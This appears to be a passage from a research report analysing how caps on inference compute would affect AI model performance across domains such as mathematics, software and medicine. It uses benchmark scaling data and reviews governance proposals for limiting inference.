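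Balachandran and colleagues explain the gap between 3SAT and TSP in the same way. A model can check a 3SAT answer one condition at a time, but proving that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. However, a model can easily compare the lengths of its routes and keep the shortest, which will be the best route if any of its attempts found it. The model still can't tell when to stop looking, but that is a narrower problem than being unable to check its work.

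Other results fit the explanation less well. The slope is close to zero on SWE-Bench Pro, where models can run code, but 6.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, where they have no tools. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench or HealthBench. On the first two, tools may already have given the models enough information. On HealthBench, the models had no other feedback, so learning their score should have helped if checking was the main obstacle.

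Ease of checking also varies by domain, since programs and proofs are usually easier to test than medical advice. It could therefore be the real cause of average differences between domains. Tasks that break this pattern can help separate the two explanations. If checking is what matters, extra compute should help much more on a medical task with a reliable test of each answer than on a mathematical task without one.

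### Which differences survive

The difference between recalling single facts and solving problems in several steps holds up best, provided the model is already thinking. On SimpleQA, many models levelled off far below the maximum score under several ways of lengthening their reasoning. The peak that Gekhman and colleagues found with filler text is consistent with this. The first few hundred tokens often help recall a great deal, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that inference compute is useless for recall.

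*Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in teacher examinations, without using obscure facts. It compared Qwen3.6-35B with thinking on and off. On Praxis, a US licensing exam, thinking raised the mathematics score by 26.1 points but the score on questions about teaching principles by only 0.9 points, even though it lengthened the answers to those questions more. On another exam's questions about teaching principles, thinking lowered the score by 2.1 points. The subjects were not matched for difficulty, so some of the gap could come from differences in how much room each score had to rise.

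Gains from test-time compute also differ between kinds of reasoning, even after adjusting for difficulty. On the ability scale in *GIM*, going from low to medium effort added 0.37 in quantitative reasoning but only 0.17 in constraint satisfaction. These figures do not isolate factual recall, but they suggest that no single return to compute applies to all reasoning.

Balachandran and colleagues inferred the difference between physics and the other sciences on GPQA Diamond from scores alone, which does not show that returns to test-time compute differ. The evidence also does not show a general gap in returns between mathematics and software, because Terminal-Bench has nearly the same slope as FrontierMath, and the flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro could come from its mix of tasks.

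The evidence doesn't show whether medicine benefits a little or a lot from more test-time compute. HealthBench's flat curve comes from runs that stopped early, and its large gain from parallel runs depends on a noisy grader. Settling the question would require medical tasks with pass rates similar to those of the mathematics problems, more reliable grading, and runs that use the compute they are allowed.

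## Which domains a limit on inference compute restrains

A cap is an upper limit on the inference compute that a model may use on a task, and it rules out every gain from compute beyond that limit. The slope of the scaling curve at the cap measures only the gain from slightly more compute, so it does not show the total gain that the cap would rule out.

### A cap as a cut through compute requirements

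Let T be the number of tokens a model has used when it first solves a task. With a budget of C tokens, a researcher can observe T only if it is no larger than C. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) therefore treats T as censored by the budget, much as a patient's survival time is censored if the patient is still alive when a medical trial ends.

If S(x) is the share of tasks with T ≤ x, then S is the scaling curve. Suppose users would spend up to B tokens on each task if they could. A cap of C tokens then lowers the share of tasks solved by

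S(B) − S(C).

Only tasks that take between C and B tokens contribute to this difference, because the model still solves easier tasks under the cap and would fail harder ones even without it.

When a model makes repeated attempts and a perfect checker grades them, the pass rate determines how much a limit on attempts reduces performance. The table compares limits of 10 and 1,000 attempts.

| Pass rate | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 1,000 attempts | Lost to the cap |
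|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |
| 0.1 | 65.1% | 100% | 34.9 points |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 100% | 90.4 points |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 63.2% | 62.2 points |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0 point |

A cap therefore restrains tasks in a certain range of difficulty within each domain, and a domain loses a lot only if many of its tasks fall in that range. The range can differ between domains. For recalling single facts, extra compute probably stops helping at a low budget. GPT-5 made its large gains on factual questions with fewer than 700 reasoning tokens per question, so a cap of several thousand tokens would hardly reduce those gains.

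A model can reach its token limit without the limit lowering its success rate much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed. The evaluators used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, and found that a much larger budget barely improved the model's success rate. The limit apparently did not cause these failures, although some of the tasks might have been solvable with far more than 5 million tokens.

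### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published estimates of how many tokens AI agents need for tasks of different lengths. An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a command line. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent used to solve it. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. In both sets, the tokens needed rise with human time t as a power law:

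tokens needed ∝ t^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so raising the token cap tenfold lets an agent take on tasks 10 to 27 times as long.

AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted law, under which an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The law may understate the rise, because its data include only tasks that some agent solved, which leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than any run was allowed.

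Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A cap just below 10 million would have prevented them from solving those tasks and, at most, made them somewhat less reliable on the others.

AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has an 80% chance of completing it. For the best models on the cybersecurity tasks, the horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The lower budget therefore mainly limits performance on tasks between those lengths. With either budget, the models usually complete much shorter tasks and often fail much longer ones.

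### The same cap on two benchmarks

Suppose that an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens in every domain. The power law then gives the following requirements.

| Human time | Tokens needed if α = 0.7 | Tokens needed if α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 350,000 | 170,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 million | 1 million |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million |
| 5 hours | 6.2 million | 10 million |
| 40 hours | 26 million | 80 million |

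A cap of 1 million tokens would block tasks longer than about 22 to 30 minutes. If a mathematics benchmark consisted of five-minute tasks and a medical one of five-hour tasks, the cap would seem to restrain medicine but not mathematics. Swapping the task lengths would reverse this result without any change in the domains.

The position of the cap matters just as much in real data. McFadyen and colleagues found little apparent gain from extra compute on software, in comparisons that started from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Over the same range, FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points to about 62%, a relative gain of about 23%.

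A cap of 1 million tokens would therefore lower software scores about as much as mathematics scores, or more if AISI's 25% means percentage points. A cap of 16 million would lower the SWE-Bench Pro score by only 0.3 points compared with a cap of 30 million.

AISI has tested its power law only on software and cybersecurity, and individual tasks vary widely around it. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. A cap on inference compute could therefore affect two benchmarks differently even if they are about equally hard for a model, simply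 because one involves more work.

### Larger tasks and extra compute on the same task

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in a February 2026 forum post that models use more inference compute than before for two reasons. They complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and they use more compute relative to the human cost of a given task. Greenblatt would use the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

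AISI's time horizons allow a rough separation of the two effects. The budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, while the horizon rose only 7-fold, from 2 hours to 14. The budget per hour of human work rose about 2.9-fold, from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. If it had stayed constant, the larger budget would have been enough for 40-hour tasks. On this estimate, most of the extra budget went to longer tasks, and the rest to using more tokens per hour of work.

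The philosopher Toby Ord replied that returns to compute at low budgets looked even better in METR's data than Greenblatt had assumed. By eye, some models' time horizons grew as the fifth power of compute or faster, so doubling the compute would allow tasks at least 32 times as long. Greenblatt answered, and Ord agreed, that those curves come from cutting off agents partway through a run. An agent that finishes its work just before the budget runs out appears to achieve nothing at any lower budget, even if it could have done the work with less compute.

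Most estimates of how a cap on inference compute affects performance come from truncated runs. An agent that knows its limit in advance might skip some checks or choose a shorter method, so these estimates could overstate the harm from a cap, especially on tasks that allow several methods.

A cap on tokens per task applies regardless of why a task needs the tokens. A cap of 1 million rules out both a ten-hour task that takes 5 million tokens and a short puzzle that takes 5 million tokens of searching.

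The distinction matters for explaining why domains differ. A limit set in tokens per hour of human work would restrain both domains about equally if the only difference is that tasks in one are longer. It would still affect them differently if compute raises success more in one domain on tasks of the same length.

### Why a ranking of domains has a date

The set of tasks that a cap restrains can change with each new model. A task may fall within the cap if the new model solves it with fewer tokens than its predecessor. The cap may also start to restrain a task that no earlier model could solve at any budget, if the new model can solve it only with more tokens than the cap allows.

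McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis and used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A cap on inference compute that barely affects an older model can therefore substantially reduce a newer model's performance.

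AISI's time-horizon estimates show the same pattern. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon of the best models grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the gap between capped and uncapped performance on these tasks is widening. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Newer models have since reached 94% on FrontierMath, but that score does not show how many tokens their solutions use or how much lower it would be under a cap of 1 million tokens.

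Model size also affects which domains a cap restrains. MIRI compared two open models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents. Across models, scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time, though returns still diminished in every period.

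The effect of a time limit can differ greatly between models of about the same age, even in a single domain. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tests agents on tasks built from scientific software. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Between 20 minutes and an hour, Astra gained 2.0 points and Qwen3.8 Max gained 30.2. A 20-minute limit would thus seem harmless in a test of Astra and severe in a test of Qwen. The figures for shorter times come from truncating one-hour runs, so agents that knew about a shorter limit might have done better.

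### Limits per run and open-ended tasks

If a cap applies to each run rather than to each task, and users can start more runs, its effect depends on how well many short runs can replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues measured the total budget at which ten parallel runs begin to outperform a single run. Dividing that budget by ten gives the length of each parallel run.

| Benchmark | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one | Tokens per run |
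|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 219,000 | 22,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

A limit of 100,000 tokens per run would be easy to get around on Humanity's Last Exam but not on the software and mathematics benchmarks. Getting around the limit helps only if someone can recognise the successful run. The difference between the benchmarks may come from the tasks' length and tools rather than their subjects.

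Open-ended tasks have no clear line between solved and unsolved, so a compute cap can lower the quality of any solution. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 such problems, including packing shapes and speeding up programs. Every agent kept improving, but the gains eventually fell below what independent fresh starts would have provided, at a budget that varied by agent and task.

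On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions produced better solutions than using them in one session or splitting them across ten. A limit of about 33 million tokens per session would not have worsened the solutions to this problem if users could run three sessions, but a limit of 10 million would have, even with the same total.

### How policy proposals use inference limits

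In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects extra inference compute to help most with tasks that have verifiable answers, require methodical reasoning or take people a long time. None of these properties is specific to one domain. Ord also notes that users can use, for example, 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. A limit on a user's average compute use could therefore leave the hardest tasks unrestrained, whereas a per-task limit would affect them directly.

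Ord's main policy concern is that inference compute weakens rules based on training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10^27. MIRI found a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed roughly 14 times as many inference tokens as models trained with 10^25. A cap on inference tokens between those two amounts would stop the models with less training from reaching that score, but not the others.

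*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern inference and notes that the EU AI Act's training-compute thresholds do not cover inference. Limits on tokens per minute are among the easiest options because providers already enforce them. Anthropic's published limits range from 30,000 input tokens per minute for its lowest tier to 10 million for its highest. Processing 50 million input tokens would take about 28 hours at the lowest tier and 5 minutes at the highest. A rate limit therefore delays a long task rather than blocking it, and mainly restrains work with a deadline. Users can also shorten the delay by spreading requests over several accounts.

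A cap that differed by domain would be harder to run, because the provider would have to identify the domain of each request. Ansari suggests that logs of which parts of a model are active could distinguish reasoning from factual recall and programming. None of the providers in the review makes such logs available.

Other proposals would set limits far above the budgets in these experiments. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the speed of AI systems at 10^20 operations per second, although he calls compute limits a somewhat blunt tool. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the cap would allow it 500 million tokens per second, or 50 million in a tenth of a second. The cap might restrain enormous systems of many models working together, but it would not affect any single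 task in AISI's data.

Much lower limits would be difficult to enforce on people who own their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and concludes that as the permitted amount of compute falls, finding hidden facilities becomes infeasible before the other parts of enforcement do. Satellites can reliably detect sites with roughly 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, but an agent working on one task needs far fewer.

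### What evaluators should report

A single score cannot show whether a cap matters. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in each of two domains with 1 million tokens. With 50 million, it solves 85% in domain A and 65% in domain B. A cap of 1 million therefore lowers the score by 25 points in A but only 5 in B, even though the capped scores are identical.

Evaluators should therefore report three figures for each domain and level of difficulty: the share of tasks solved under the cap, the share solved only above it, and the share unsolved at the largest budget tested. The last figure includes both tasks the model cannot solve with any amount of compute and tasks it could solve with more. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

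Evaluators should also test every domain at the same budgets, from well below the proposed cap to well above it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same for comparisons between generations of models. Evaluators should count tokens the same way in every domain, including text that an agent rereads, and apply the same rules for resubmitting answers and ending runs. METR adds that evaluators should tell agents their budget and how they will be scored, since both can change how the agents work.

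Each domain needs enough tasks that current models can solve only some of the time. When a benchmark saturates, evaluators can lower the budget instead of adding harder tasks. METR cites an AISI evaluation in which success rates without a cap of 2.5 million tokens were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. The cap made it possible to tell models apart, but it also hid what they could do with more compute. Harder tasks would keep the models distinguishable at large budgets too.
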